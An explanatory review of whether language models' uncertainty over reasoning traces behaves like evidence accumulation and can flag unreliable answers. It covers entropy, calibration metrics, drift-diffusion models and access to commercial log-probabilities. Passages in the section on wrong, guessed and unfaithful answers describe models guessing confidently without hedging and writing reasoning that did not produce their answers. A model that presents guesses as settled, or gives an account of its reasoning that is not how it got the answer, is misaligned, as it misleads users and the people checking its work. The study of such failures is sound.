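# Uncertainty trajectories in language-model reasoning: do they behave like evidence accumulation, and do they reveal unreliable answers?

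## What is the idea, and what must one know to follow it?

A large language model often writes out reasoning before it answers a question. At every point in that text, it assigns probabilities to what could come next, so researchers can measure how its uncertainty changes as the reasoning proceeds. This pattern of change is called an uncertainty trajectory. Psychologists and neuroscientists describe many decisions as evidence accumulation, in which noisy evidence builds up until there is enough to decide. Researchers study whether uncertainty trajectories in language models also fit this description, and whether they help identify unreliable answers.

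*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the practical problem. Qwen 3, a small open model, was given two versions of a school mathematics question that differed only in a person's name and the size of a die. Both asked how much more likely one outcome was than two odd rolls in a row. Both times, the model correctly calculated the two probabilities as 50% and 25%, and noted that "how much more likely" could mean a difference or a ratio. It settled on the difference in one case and gave the right answer, 25%, but settled on the ratio in the other and gave the wrong answer, 200%.

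The style of the second answer doesn't show that it is wrong. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, writes that language models produce right and wrong answers with "equal surface fluency". A reader without the answer key needs some other sign, and the model's uncertainty while writing might be one. In the die example, uncertainty was higher in the wrong text at the beginning, in the middle and at the end. It also jumped to about 2.4 times its average in the surrounding text where the model settled on the ratio. But the right text also had a peak, where the model settled on the difference, and the largest peaks in both texts came at the opening and at the "Final Answer" heading. A spike alone therefore doesn't show that an answer is wrong. If there is a usable signal, it lies in the overall pattern, and one pair of texts picked for illustration cannot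 establish that.

### Tokens, entropy and reasoning traces

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to one and are called the next-token probability distribution. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. Always picking the most probable token should give the same text on every run. Drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities gives different texts, and sometimes different answers.

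Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability over the alternatives:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over all the tokens, and p is the probability of each. Suppose the model gives probability 0.5 to "the" and 0.5 to "a". Each contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 bits, so the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, and with all the probability on one token it is zero. Some papers use natural logarithms and report entropy in nats; one bit is about 0.69 nats.

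When the vocabulary is large, a model that is almost certain of its next token can have the same entropy as a model with two tokens exactly tied. In a worked case from Grünefeld and colleagues, a model gives probability 0.95 to one token and spreads the other 0.05 evenly over the remaining 49,999. They call the resulting entropy small, but the formula gives about 1.07 bits, slightly more than for the coin toss, and nearly all of it comes from the improbable tokens. This is one reason to record other quantities alongside entropy. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026), for example, also uses the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, which is wide when the model is almost certain and zero when the two are tied.

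A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a model generates between the question and its final answer. In early work, researchers obtained traces by prompting the model with a few problems and worked solutions, whose format it imitated. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write traces that can run to thousands of tokens. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes the successful attempts more probable. Grünefeld and colleagues point out that this reward depends only on the final answer, not on whether the trace is valid. Researchers also disagree about how far a trace reflects the computation behind the answer.

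According to *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), most tokens in a reasoning trace are predictable, meaning that models generate them with low entropy. These are typically word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. The paper calls the high-entropy minority "forking tokens" because different choices there lead the reasoning down different branches. It sets the entropy threshold so that about a fifth of tokens count as forking tokens.

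An uncertainty trajectory is the sequence of uncertainty values along one reasoning trace. These values may measure uncertainty about the next token of the reasoning (trace uncertainty) or about the final answer (answer uncertainty). Answer uncertainty can be low even when the model divides its probability evenly between "so" and "therefore" as the next word. Researchers estimate answer uncertainty from the reasoning written so far, for instance by having the model finish the problem several times from that point.

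### Confidence at the end, and how to score it

Any use of the trajectory has to be judged against a much simpler measure, final-answer confidence, which is a single value taken when the model gives its answer. It can be the probability of the answer's tokens, a percentage that the model states on request, or the entropy at the last step. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that many commercial models do not give access to token probabilities, whereas a stated percentage is available from any model. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a percentage stated before the reasoning, which estimates the model's chance of solving the problem, from one stated afterwards, which estimates the chance that this particular answer is right.

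A model's confidence in its final answer helps predict whether that answer is correct. On 12,032 questions from a hard multiple-choice exam, *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) reports that the answer entropy of DeepSeek-v3.2 averaged 0.844 nats when the model was right and 1.567 nats when it was wrong. That experiment used a single pass, with no trajectory. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) examines confidence that models state as a percentage. It reports an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the actual probability of being correct in five reasoning models, against 0.48 in the other models it covers.

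Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced a competing method that needs more computation, self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The model answers the same question several times with random sampling, and the most frequent answer is chosen. In their example, a problem about selling eggs, two traces reach the correct $18 by different routes and a third goes wrong. With 40 traces per question, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%. The share of traces that agree also serves as a confidence score. It can be useful even when the model's own probabilities are not. Wang and colleagues found that, after adjusting for length, the model assigned about the same probability to each of its traces. But forty traces use around 12,000 tokens per question, by Zhao's estimate. Thoria and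 colleagues also observe that when a model makes the same mistake every time, agreement makes the wrong answer look reliable.

A confidence score, whatever its source, should be calibrated and should help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, ran several models on a quiz about reading charts. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but the first was right 97.1% of the time and the second 84.3%. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises such mismatches. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. As Finlay and colleagues explain, a model that is right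 70% of the time and states 70% confidence for every answer looks well calibrated, with a low ECE, but its confidence gives no hint about which answers are wrong.

A good score should also rank right answers above wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open mathematical problems before attempting them. The estimates averaged 61.7%, but the model solved only nine problems, or 10.3%. Pairing each of the nine solved problems with each of the 78 unsolved ones gives 702 pairs, and the AUROC of 0.714 means that the solved problem had the higher estimate in about 71%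 of them. The estimates were far too high, and so badly calibrated, but their ranking would still have helped a mathematician decide which problems to try first.

AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when failures are rare. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a detector that flags 40 of them along with 95 right answers catches 80% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of only 10%. That looks good on the curve behind AUROC, but about 70% of the detector's flags are mistaken. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) argues for using precision and recall on such unbalanced data. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that are flagged. PR-AUC summarises the trade-off between them across all thresholds. Its chance level is the failure rate, so a value means little without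 that rate. In the experiments of Thoria and colleagues, failure rates ranged from 5% to 84%, so a PR-AUC of 0.5 would be ten times chance at the lowest rate and below chance at the highest.

### The two claims

The proposal that a model's uncertainty behaves like accumulating evidence, and so reveals unreliable answers, contains two claims that need separate tests.

The descriptive claim is that uncertainty changes over a reasoning trace as an accumulation-to-bound model predicts. In such a model, noisy evidence moves a running total from a starting point, at an average rate called the drift, until the total reaches a bound and triggers a choice. *Knowing When to Move* (2026) reviews models of this type for people in traffic, who may be choosing whether to cross the road or wait. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) applied methods from this tradition to seven language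 models, which judged which of two letters had appeared more often in a sequence. They measured how much each letter influenced the answer, and they state that the result describes behaviour and does not estimate an accumulator inside the model. The descriptive claim needs the same caution, because a curve may fit the measurements well even if nothing in the network adds up evidence.

The practical claim is that unusual trajectories identify bad answers better than final-answer confidence does. Final confidence already separates many right answers from wrong ones, so a trajectory score must do more than beat chance to be worth measuring. Zhao claims specifically that whether answer uncertainty falls at every step predicts correctness better than the uncertainty left at the final step.

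Whether a language model accumulates evidence and whether its uncertainty trajectory reveals unreliable answers are separate questions. A language model might add up evidence until it reaches a bound, but in the simplest accumulation models the final total already contains everything the path could reveal about which answer is right, so recording the path would add no information. A language model might instead accumulate nothing and settle on its answer abruptly, within a sentence. Even then, traces that settle late, or settle and then waver, might end in error more often than others, which would make them a useful warning sign.

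### Wrong, guessed and unfaithful answers

The practical claim also depends on what counts as a bad answer. The simplest kind is a wrong answer, which disagrees with the answer key. The 200% in the die problem is wrong, even though the written reasoning leads to it.

A guessed answer is one that the model gives without support from its reasoning, though it may happen to be right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because training and evaluation reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty, as an exam does when a blank answer scores zero. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) provoked guesses in five open models by deleting the key detail from factual questions. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification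 or declined about a third of the time and answered the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong. Across complete and incomplete questions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might", and hedging barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56). The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the experiment doesn't show whether a full reasoning trace would have revealed the guesses.

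An answer is unfaithful if the stated reasoning, or trace, did not produce it. The trace may be sound and the answer correct, but the model reached the answer some other way and wrote the trace to justify it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that one Gemma 4 model often converged on its final answer after 13% to 23% of the trace. In those cases, most of the text came after the answer had settled, which is some reason to suspect unfaithfulness. It is not proof, since the early part may have produced the answer and the rest may be checking it. To find out, a researcher has to alter or remove parts of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

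An answer key identifies unreliable answers only when they are wrong. Any study that scores a detector against the key counts lucky guesses and correct answers with invented reasoning as successes, so a high AUROC doesn't show whether the detector would catch either.

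## How do accumulation-to-bound models work?

Accumulation-to-bound models descend from the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945 as a statistical procedure for choosing between two hypotheses with as little data as possible. The investigator examines the observations one at a time and stops as soon as they favour one hypothesis strongly enough, whereas a conventional test fixes the amount of data in advance. Psychologists later adopted the idea as a model of quick human choices, and neuroscientists found activity in monkeys' brains that resembles it.

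### Wald's test

Call the two hypotheses A and B. For each observation x, the investigator works out how much more probable x is under A than under B, and takes the logarithm:

log-likelihood ratio = ln [P(x | A) / P(x | B)]

A positive value favours A and a negative value favours B. The investigator adds each value to a running total, choosing A if the total reaches an upper bound and B if it reaches a lower one. If A and B were equally probable at the start, the total equals the log-odds of A, which is the logarithm of A's probability divided by B's.

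The bounds follow from the errors that the investigator will tolerate. Let α be the acceptable chance of choosing A when B is true, and β the acceptable chance of choosing B when A is true. Then

upper bound = ln [(1 − β) / α]  and  lower bound = ln [β / (1 − α)]

Every sequence of observations that ends exactly at the upper bound is more probable under A than under B by the same factor. So the probability of ending there when A is true (1 − β) is that factor times the probability of ending there when B is true (α). In practice the formulas are approximate, because the last observation usually takes the total slightly past the bound.

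Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.6 or 0.4, and we want to find out which with at most 5% errors in either direction. A head is 1.5 times as probable for the first coin as for the second, so each head adds ln 1.5, or about 0.405, to the running total. Each tail subtracts the same amount. The upper bound is ln (0.95/0.05) = ln 19, or about 2.94. Reaching it would take 7.26 more heads than tails, and since the lead must be a whole number, the test stops at 8. The odds are then 1.5⁸, or about 25.6 to 1, which gives an error rate of 1/26.6, or 3.8%.

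The mean number of tosses follows from the average final lead. The lead at the end is 8 in the right direction 96.2% of the time and 8 in the wrong direction 3.8% of the time, so it averages 7.4 in the right direction. Each toss moves the lead by an average of 0.2 in that direction, so the test takes 7.4/0.2 = 37 tosses on average. A test with a fixed number of tosses would need between 75 and 80 for the same error rate. The accumulation test needs fewer on average because it can stop early when most tosses agree, after as few as 8.

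Observations can carry different weights. Gold and Shadlen (2002) describe how Alan Turing's codebreakers used much the same procedure during the Second World War, before Wald published his. They compared two coded German messages letter by letter to find out whether the machines that produced them had been in the same state. If so, about one pair of letters in 13 would match, as in ordinary German text. Otherwise, about one in 26 would. A match therefore adds ln 2, or 0.69, and a mismatch subtracts only 0.04, so it takes about 17 mismatches to cancel one match. The team also used the bounds to decide when to give up on one pair of messages and turn to another.

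Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues (2016) point out in *Diffusion Decision Model* that this proof applies only to a choice between two alternatives whose properties are known, not to a series of decisions of mixed difficulty made with the same bounds. If the coin's probabilities were really 0.51 and 0.49, stopping at a lead of 8 would give the wrong answer 42% of the time and take 63 tosses on average.

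Adding up the values also assumes that the observations are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. If someone reports each toss twice, a reported lead of 8 is a real lead of only 4, and the error rate is 16.5% rather than the 3.8% implied by the total. An investigator can correct for this dependence by computing each ratio given the earlier observations, but must know how the observations depend on one another.

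*CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) applies Wald's test to language models. It samples answers as in self-consistency, treats each one as an observation, and stops when one answer has a large enough lead over the runner-up. Independence is a reasonable assumption here because each answer comes from a separate run. The tokens of a single reasoning trace are not independent in this way, because the model computes each one from all the text before it. A trace that repeats an earlier conclusion in new words is much like a person who reports each coin toss twice.

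### The drift-diffusion model

If the observations become smaller and more frequent until evidence arrives continuously, Wald's test turns into the drift-diffusion model. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff developed the standard version for human choices in the 1970s. Its basic equation is

dX = v dt + s dW

X is the accumulated evidence, which starts at zero. In each short interval dt it moves by v dt on average, where v is the drift, plus a random amount, s dW, where s sets the size of the noise. The decision ends when X reaches +a, the bound for the right answer, or −a, the bound for the wrong one. Two formulas give the results:

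error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av/s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. In the coin example, the lead drifts by 0.2 per toss with a variance of 0.96, and the bound is 8. The formulas give an error rate of 3.4% and a mean of 37.2 tosses, close to the exact values of 3.8% and 37.0. Doubling v, a and s together changes neither result, so researchers fix one of the three, usually s, and estimate the others.

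The table gives the results for a few settings, starting from v = 1, a = 1 and s = 1. Time is in arbitrary units.

| Setting | Error rate | Mean decision time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting values | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Drift doubled | 1.8% | 0.48 |
| Drift zero | 50% | 1.00 |
| Bounds twice as far away | 1.8% | 1.93 |
| Bounds half as far away | 26.9% | 0.23 |
| Start halfway to the right bound | 3.2% | 0.44 |
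| Start halfway to the wrong bound | 35.6% | 0.79 |

Drift represents the quality of the evidence. Higher drift makes decisions faster and more accurate. With zero drift, noise alone still carries the process to a bound. The result is a guess, but the final total doesn't distinguish it from a well-founded choice.

The distance to the bounds represents how cautious the decision-maker is. Doubling it reduces errors by the same amount as doubling the drift, but decisions take four times as long as they would with the doubled drift. Researchers therefore measure time as well, because they can't distinguish an able decision-maker from a cautious one by accuracy alone.

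The starting point represents a bias toward one answer before any evidence arrives. This bias makes the favoured answer faster and more frequent, whether or not it is correct.

The last component is non-decision time, the time a person spends taking in the stimulus and pressing the key. It lengthens every response but does not affect accuracy.

The model also predicts how decision times spread out. Some paths go almost straight to a bound and others wander, so a few decisions take much longer than the rest and the distribution has a long right tail. In *The Diffusion Decision Model*, Ratcliff and McKoon (2008) report that lowering the drift typically delays the slow end of the distribution about four times as much as the fast end. Moving the bounds apart delays the slow end only about twice as much as the fast end. Researchers can use this difference to work out whether people slowed down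 because the evidence got worse or because they got more careful.

With a neutral starting point, this simple model predicts that wrong decisions take exactly as long as right ones, which human data almost always contradict. People's errors tend to be slower than their correct responses when the task is hard and they are being careful, and faster when the task is easy or they are in a hurry. Ratcliff's full model accounts for this by letting the drift and the starting point vary from trial to trial. Ratcliff and McKoon illustrate the effect of drift with a mixture of two kinds of trial. High-drift trials take 400 milliseconds and are wrong 5% of the time, while low-drift trials take 600 milliseconds and are wrong 20% of the time. Within each kind, errors are as fast as correct responses. But most of the errors come from the low-drift trials, so overall the errors average 560 milliseconds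 and the correct responses about 490. Variation in the starting point makes errors faster than correct responses, because the errors come mostly from trials that began near the wrong bound and so reached it quickly.

### Leaks, races and moving bounds

The drift-diffusion model keeps every piece of evidence for ever. In a leaky accumulator, the total decays as new evidence comes in:

dX = (v − kX) dt + s dW

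The total loses more as it grows, so on average it levels off at v/k. If the bound lies above that level, the total can reach it only through a run of favourable noise. Early evidence has mostly leaked away by the time of the decision, so late evidence counts for more. If k is negative, the total grows faster as it gets larger, and early evidence counts for more.

Some models give each answer its own accumulator. In the leaky competing accumulator, each total leaks at rate k and pushes the other down at rate w. Subtracting one total's equation from the other's gives a difference that leaks at rate k − w. When k and w are equal, leak and competition cancel, and the difference behaves like the X of the drift-diffusion model. *The physics of optimal decision making* analysed six models of two-way choice and showed that all but one reduce to drift-diffusion in this way. The exception is the pure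 race, where each accumulator counts only the evidence for its own answer and the first to reach its bound wins. Choices and decision times may not be enough to tell the other models apart.

Race models extend easily to more than two answers, whereas Ratcliff and colleagues write that the two-choice diffusion model has no simple extension. *The simplest complete model of choice response time* (Brown and Heathcote, 2008) describes the linear ballistic accumulator, in which each option has its own independent accumulator and all of them race to a common threshold. The paper applies the model to data from five earlier experiments. Each total rises in a straight line without noise, but the starting points and speeds vary from trial to trial. Suppose the threshold is 1, the right answer starts at 0.2 and rises by 1 per second, and a wrong answer starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.7 per second. The wrong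 answer wins, at 0.71 seconds against 0.80, because of its head start. Since this model produces smooth paths and the diffusion model produces jagged ones, the smoothness of a path isn't evidence for or against accumulation.

Bounds may also move. If a decision-maker doesn't know how hard a problem is, a long wait without a decision suggests that the evidence is poor and more waiting will gain little. Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues explain in *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* that it can then be optimal to lower the bounds as time passes. Late decisions then rest on less evidence than early ones, whereas fixed bounds require the same total for every decision. This difference would explain why people are less confident in late decisions. An urgency signal has a similar effect because it multiplies the evidence by a factor that grows with time, and doubling the evidence is the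 same as halving the bound.

Most human data favour fixed bounds, although collapsing bounds are attractive in theory. Ratcliff and colleagues report a comparison of hundreds of participants, from ten studies in three laboratories, in which the fixed-bound model described the great majority better than either collapsing bounds or urgency. Most of the support for the alternatives came from monkeys, or from people tested with procedures designed for monkeys. Other studies that favour changing bounds mostly used unusual tasks, such as those with very long decision times or evidence that changes slowly. *Knowing When to Move* finds that studies differ on whether decreasing bounds improve the fit in traffic, where the evidence changes as a car approaches. The human preference for fixed bounds may therefore not carry over to longer decisions.

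### Evidence from human response times

Much of the evidence comes from a task in which a person watches a cloud of moving dots. Some move together to the left or right, the rest move at random, and the person presses a key to report the common direction. The experimenter sets the difficulty by changing the share of dots that move together. Ratcliff and McKoon ran three such experiments with students, each designed to change only one component of the model.

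The first experiment varied difficulty. As the share of dots moving together rose from 5% to 50%, accuracy rose from 58% to 94% and the mean response time fell from about 660 to 550 milliseconds. The slow end of the response-time distribution shifted by up to 300 milliseconds and the fast end by less than 40, as expected from a change in drift. The model fitted all six difficulty levels when only drift varied between them. The fitted non-decision time was 418 milliseconds, so well over half of a typical response time was spent on something other than weighing evidence.

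In the second experiment, Ratcliff and McKoon told participants to be as fast as possible in some blocks and as accurate as possible in others. The instruction to be accurate slowed median responses by 120 to 200 milliseconds and raised accuracy by at most 6 percentage points. Ratcliff and McKoon could account for this by setting the bounds about 40% further apart and changing nothing else. In the third experiment, one direction was correct on three trials out of four. This moved the fitted starting point towards the more common answer, to about a third of the way from that answer's bound to the other, and had little effect on the drift.

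These results support the theory more strongly than a good fit to a single curve would. A flexible model can usually match average times, but here each of three manipulations changed mainly the parameter that the theory assigns to it. Ratcliff and colleagues show that averages can mislead. In data from a letter-recognition task, a model fitted to accuracy and median times matched the medians well but missed the fastest and slowest responses by several hundred milliseconds. Even full distributions don't always distinguish between models. When Ratcliff simulated decisions whose drift built up over the first 50 milliseconds, a model with constant drift fitted them almost perfectly.

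Findings are less consistent when evidence arrives in separate pieces, as it did for Wald. In these expanded judgement tasks, people see a series of items, such as lines or coloured patches, and judge the series as a whole. Some of the studies that Ratcliff and colleagues review found that late items counted for more than early ones, and others found the reverse. In one task, decision times varied far more than a simple random walk allows, and a model that accumulated only the large pieces of evidence fitted better. People must combine each item with their memory of the earlier ones, and little is known about how they do this.

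### Evidence from neurons

The neural evidence comes mainly from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the brain's surface involved in directing attention and eye movements. Jamie Roitman and Michael Shadlen trained monkeys on the moving-dots task and let them answer at any time by looking at one of two targets. The monkeys answered faster and more accurately when the motion was stronger. Roitman and Shadlen recorded from LIP neurons that respond when the animal is about to look at one of the targets. While the monkey watched the dots, the firing rate of these neurons rose before it chose that target, and rose more steeply when the motion was strong and the decision quick.

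The other half of the theory is the bound. *Optimal Decisions*, by Holmes, Shea-Brown and colleagues, describes firing rates in eye-movement areas as rising to a fixed threshold just before the eyes move. *Decision-making with multiple alternatives* (Churchland, Kiani and Shadlen, 2008) compared decisions between two directions with decisions between four. With four options, the firing rate started lower but reached the same level by the end. Because the rate had to rise further, Churchland and colleagues infer that the monkeys required more evidence. With more options, chance is more likely to produce a run of evidence for a wrong one, so it makes sense to require more evidence before deciding.

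Yang and Shadlen (2007) write that this mechanism "mimics statistical decision processes" in which log-likelihood ratios add up. The recordings support only a resemblance, because they show that firing rates follow the course of a decision but not that the decision depends on them. The ramps are also averages over many trials, and researchers dispute whether firing rates rise gradually or jump on a single trial.

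The monkeys' response times also don't fit the standard diffusion model. Ratcliff and McKoon note that the response times in Roitman and Shadlen's data have a nearly symmetric distribution, without the long right tail that the model requires and that people show in the same task. Jochen Ditterich, who analysed these data, proposed that the rate of accumulation increases during the first second. So the best-known neural evidence for accumulation supports the general idea better than it supports the standard model.

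### Predictions for a language model

These models were not designed for long reasoning. Ratcliff and McKoon restrict theirs to single-stage decisions that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds, and they give reasoning tasks as an example of what it doesn't cover. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling response times for two choice decisions*, suggest that much slower responses probably involve several attempts at a decision. A reasoning trace in which a model tries one method, drops it and tries another resembles a series of attempts more than a single path to a bound. The human evidence therefore gives no particular reason to expect the theory to fit reasoning traces well, but the theory is specific enough to test.

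To apply an accumulation-to-bound model to language-model reasoning, a researcher needs substitutes for evidence and time. The natural substitute for evidence is the log-odds of the leading answers, estimated from the reasoning so far, and for time it is the number of tokens or reasoning steps. Decision time is then the number of steps until commitment, the point after which the preferred answer no longer changes. Text that restates the question or formats the answer would count as non-decision time.

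The log-odds should climb faster on easier questions, with earlier commitment and fewer errors. This is a weak test, because almost any theory of reasoning predicts that easy questions take less work. The distribution of trace lengths is more informative, since harder questions should lengthen the slowest traces much more than the fastest ones.

If the bound is fixed, the log-odds at the point of commitment should be the same for easy and hard questions, and for short and long traces. If they are lower in traces that commit late, the bound collapses over time. If they vary with no pattern, there may be no bound. Telling the model to be brief should lower the log-odds at commitment without changing how fast they climb, just as the instruction to be fast lowered the bound but not the rate of accumulation for Ratcliff and McKoon's students.

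Researchers can also force an answer by cutting a trace short and making the language model respond immediately. Psychologists similarly require people to respond at a signal. The diffusion model treats such responses as a mixture in which some come from decisions that have already reached a bound and the rest come from partial evidence or guessing. Ratcliff and colleagues say the human data could not distinguish partial evidence from guessing. Under this model, forced answers should become more accurate as the cut comes later, then level off once nearly all traces have reached a bound.

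Prior information should move the starting point. If a model learns that option A is correct three times in four, the log-odds of A should begin at ln 3, about 1.1, before any reasoning, and later evidence should move them by the same amounts as it would without the prior. Under perfect accumulation, a piece of evidence has the same effect wherever it appears. A larger effect near the end would point to a leak, and a larger effect near the beginning would point to a total that reinforces itself. In a system that waits for one decisive piece of evidence, the log-odds would instead stay roughly flat and then jump.

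Longer traces for wrong answers are compatible with accumulation but hardly support it. Across a whole benchmark, wrong answers should take longer under almost any theory, because hard questions produce both long traces and most of the errors. If a model answers the same question many times with the same drift and no initial bias, accumulation predicts that its wrong answers will take as long as its right ones.

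## What in a language model could play the part of accumulated evidence?

In the diffusion model, accumulated evidence is a single number whose sign shows which answer is ahead and whose size shows by how much. A language model has no ready-made equivalent, so researchers must construct one from what they can measure. The main candidates are the model's uncertainty about the next token, the probability it gives an answer when forced to answer partway through its reasoning, the spread of answers when it finishes the same partial trace many times, and readouts from its internal activations.

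### How to compute the signals

Next-token uncertainty takes the least computation to measure. The model already computes the next-token distribution, so recording its entropy, or the gap between the two most probable tokens, adds almost no work. Grünefeld and colleagues also record p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token. This is largest when p is 0.5 and close to zero when the model is almost certain. Their third measure estimates how much p would change if the model's parameters were slightly different, which they interpret as a sign of how well training has prepared the model for that prediction. This measure requires access to the weights, because it uses a gradient over all the parameters at every token.

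Forcing the model to answer partway through its reasoning shows its current preference more directly. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, cut the reasoning traces of five open models at every tenth of their length. After each cut, they added a marker that ends the reasoning, had the model generate a single token, and recorded the probabilities of the option letters in a multiple-choice question. The log-odds can be calculated from these probabilities. This takes little extra compute, because the model has to process the partial trace but generate only one token per cut.

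Any inserted text might change these probabilities, so Ballon and colleagues ran controls of the same length. The original traces raised accuracy by 18.1 to 33.1 percentage points over answering without reasoning. Random tokens changed it by between −3.9 and +4.2 points, and a trace from another question by between −18.4 and +3.0. The original tokens in scrambled order raised it by 0.3 to 10.8 points. Forced answers therefore depend mostly on the content of the reasoning, but formatting can still distort them. Qwen3-8B put a typesetting command for a boxed answer in 27% of its traces, which biased its forced answers towards option A. This made its measured accuracy fall sharply in the last tenth of the trace, a drop that could be mistaken for a late change of mind.

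A forced answer can also differ from the answer that further reasoning would produce. In another experiment, Ballon and colleagues gave stronger models the first fifth of a weaker model's trace, choosing cases where the weaker model's forced answer was wrong. On 198 difficult science questions, the stronger models were right 20.8% to 34.1% of the time when they had to answer immediately, and 42.9% to 68.1% when they could continue reasoning.

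Resampling measures which final answers a model tends to reach from a given point in its reasoning. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) stopped at every 16th token of a trace, had the model finish the problem 16 times from there, and counted the final answers. For a trace of 240 tokens, this means 256 continuations, or about 31,000 tokens if each continuation is as long as the part of the trace that remained. The number of generated tokens grows with the square of the trace's length, so a trace of 5,000 tokens would need about 12.5 million.

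Even then the estimates are coarse. With 16 continuations, the largest finite log-odds comes from a 15-to-1 split and is ln 15 = 2.7, below the bound of 2.94 in the coin example. When all 16 agree, a researcher can't tell whether the true probability is 95% or 99.9%.

The last candidate comes from the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. A researcher records them and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the final answer from them. A trained probe takes little compute to run at every token, but the method requires the model's weights and a set of labelled traces. Like the recordings from monkeys' brains, a probe can show that activations track a decision but not that the decision depends on them.

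### Access to commercial models

Outsiders can't take most of these measurements on the leading commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for token log-probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support. Other models in the family support it, but that setting leaves no reasoning to measure. OpenAI's programming reference, *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*, adds that a token's log-probability is available only if the token is among the 20 most probable. Users also reported in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that several GPT-5 models returned server errors when asked for more than one alternative per token.

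Google has withdrawn access to the alternatives for each token. In July 2025, its *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explained how to obtain up to 20. A user, J_Kvt, later asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, why newer models returned none. The reply was that Gemini 3.X models no longer provide them, and that this is intended.

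Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. Developers can see only a summary written by a different model. Claude 4.6 and later models also reject requests that supply the start of the reply, which rules out the usual way of continuing or cutting short a partial trace. Anthropic's guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software lists the log-probability setting as ignored.

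A limit of 20 tokens affects entropy more than it affects the gap between the two most probable tokens. In the earlier example, one token has probability 0.95 and 49,999 others share the rest. The full entropy is 1.07 bits, but the 20 most probable tokens contribute only 0.07 bits. Some measures are designed to avoid this problem. *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026), for instance, computes uncertainty from only the log-probabilities of the top few tokens.

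Because of these restrictions, nearly all the evidence on trajectories comes from open models, most of them much smaller than the commercial ones.

### Choices of wording

Next-token entropy is the easiest signal to obtain, but it is a poor substitute for evidence. Suppose a problem asks for the total cost of some apples and some pears. The model may be equally likely to start with either fruit, which gives an entropy of 1 bit at that word, even though the order doesn't affect the total. Conversely, a model that has misread the question can write out the wrong calculation with almost no uncertainty at any token.

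Most of the entropy in a trace comes from a small number of words. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* examined about a million tokens and found that just over half had an entropy below 0.01. According to *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total, and the largest contributions come mainly from transition words. The paper concludes that average entropy is a rough count of these words. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) also found transition markers, rather than technical terms, in the high-entropy parts of traces. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) gives "since", "therefore" and "thus" as typical examples.

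*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) also measured how widely the model spreads its attention over the earlier text. At words such as "Maybe", "Wait", "First" and "okay", the next token was uncertain even though attention was concentrated on a few places, which suggests that the uncertainty there does not come from drawing on scattered information. Many symbols and formulas had both high entropy and widely spread attention, so high entropy is not limited to connecting words.

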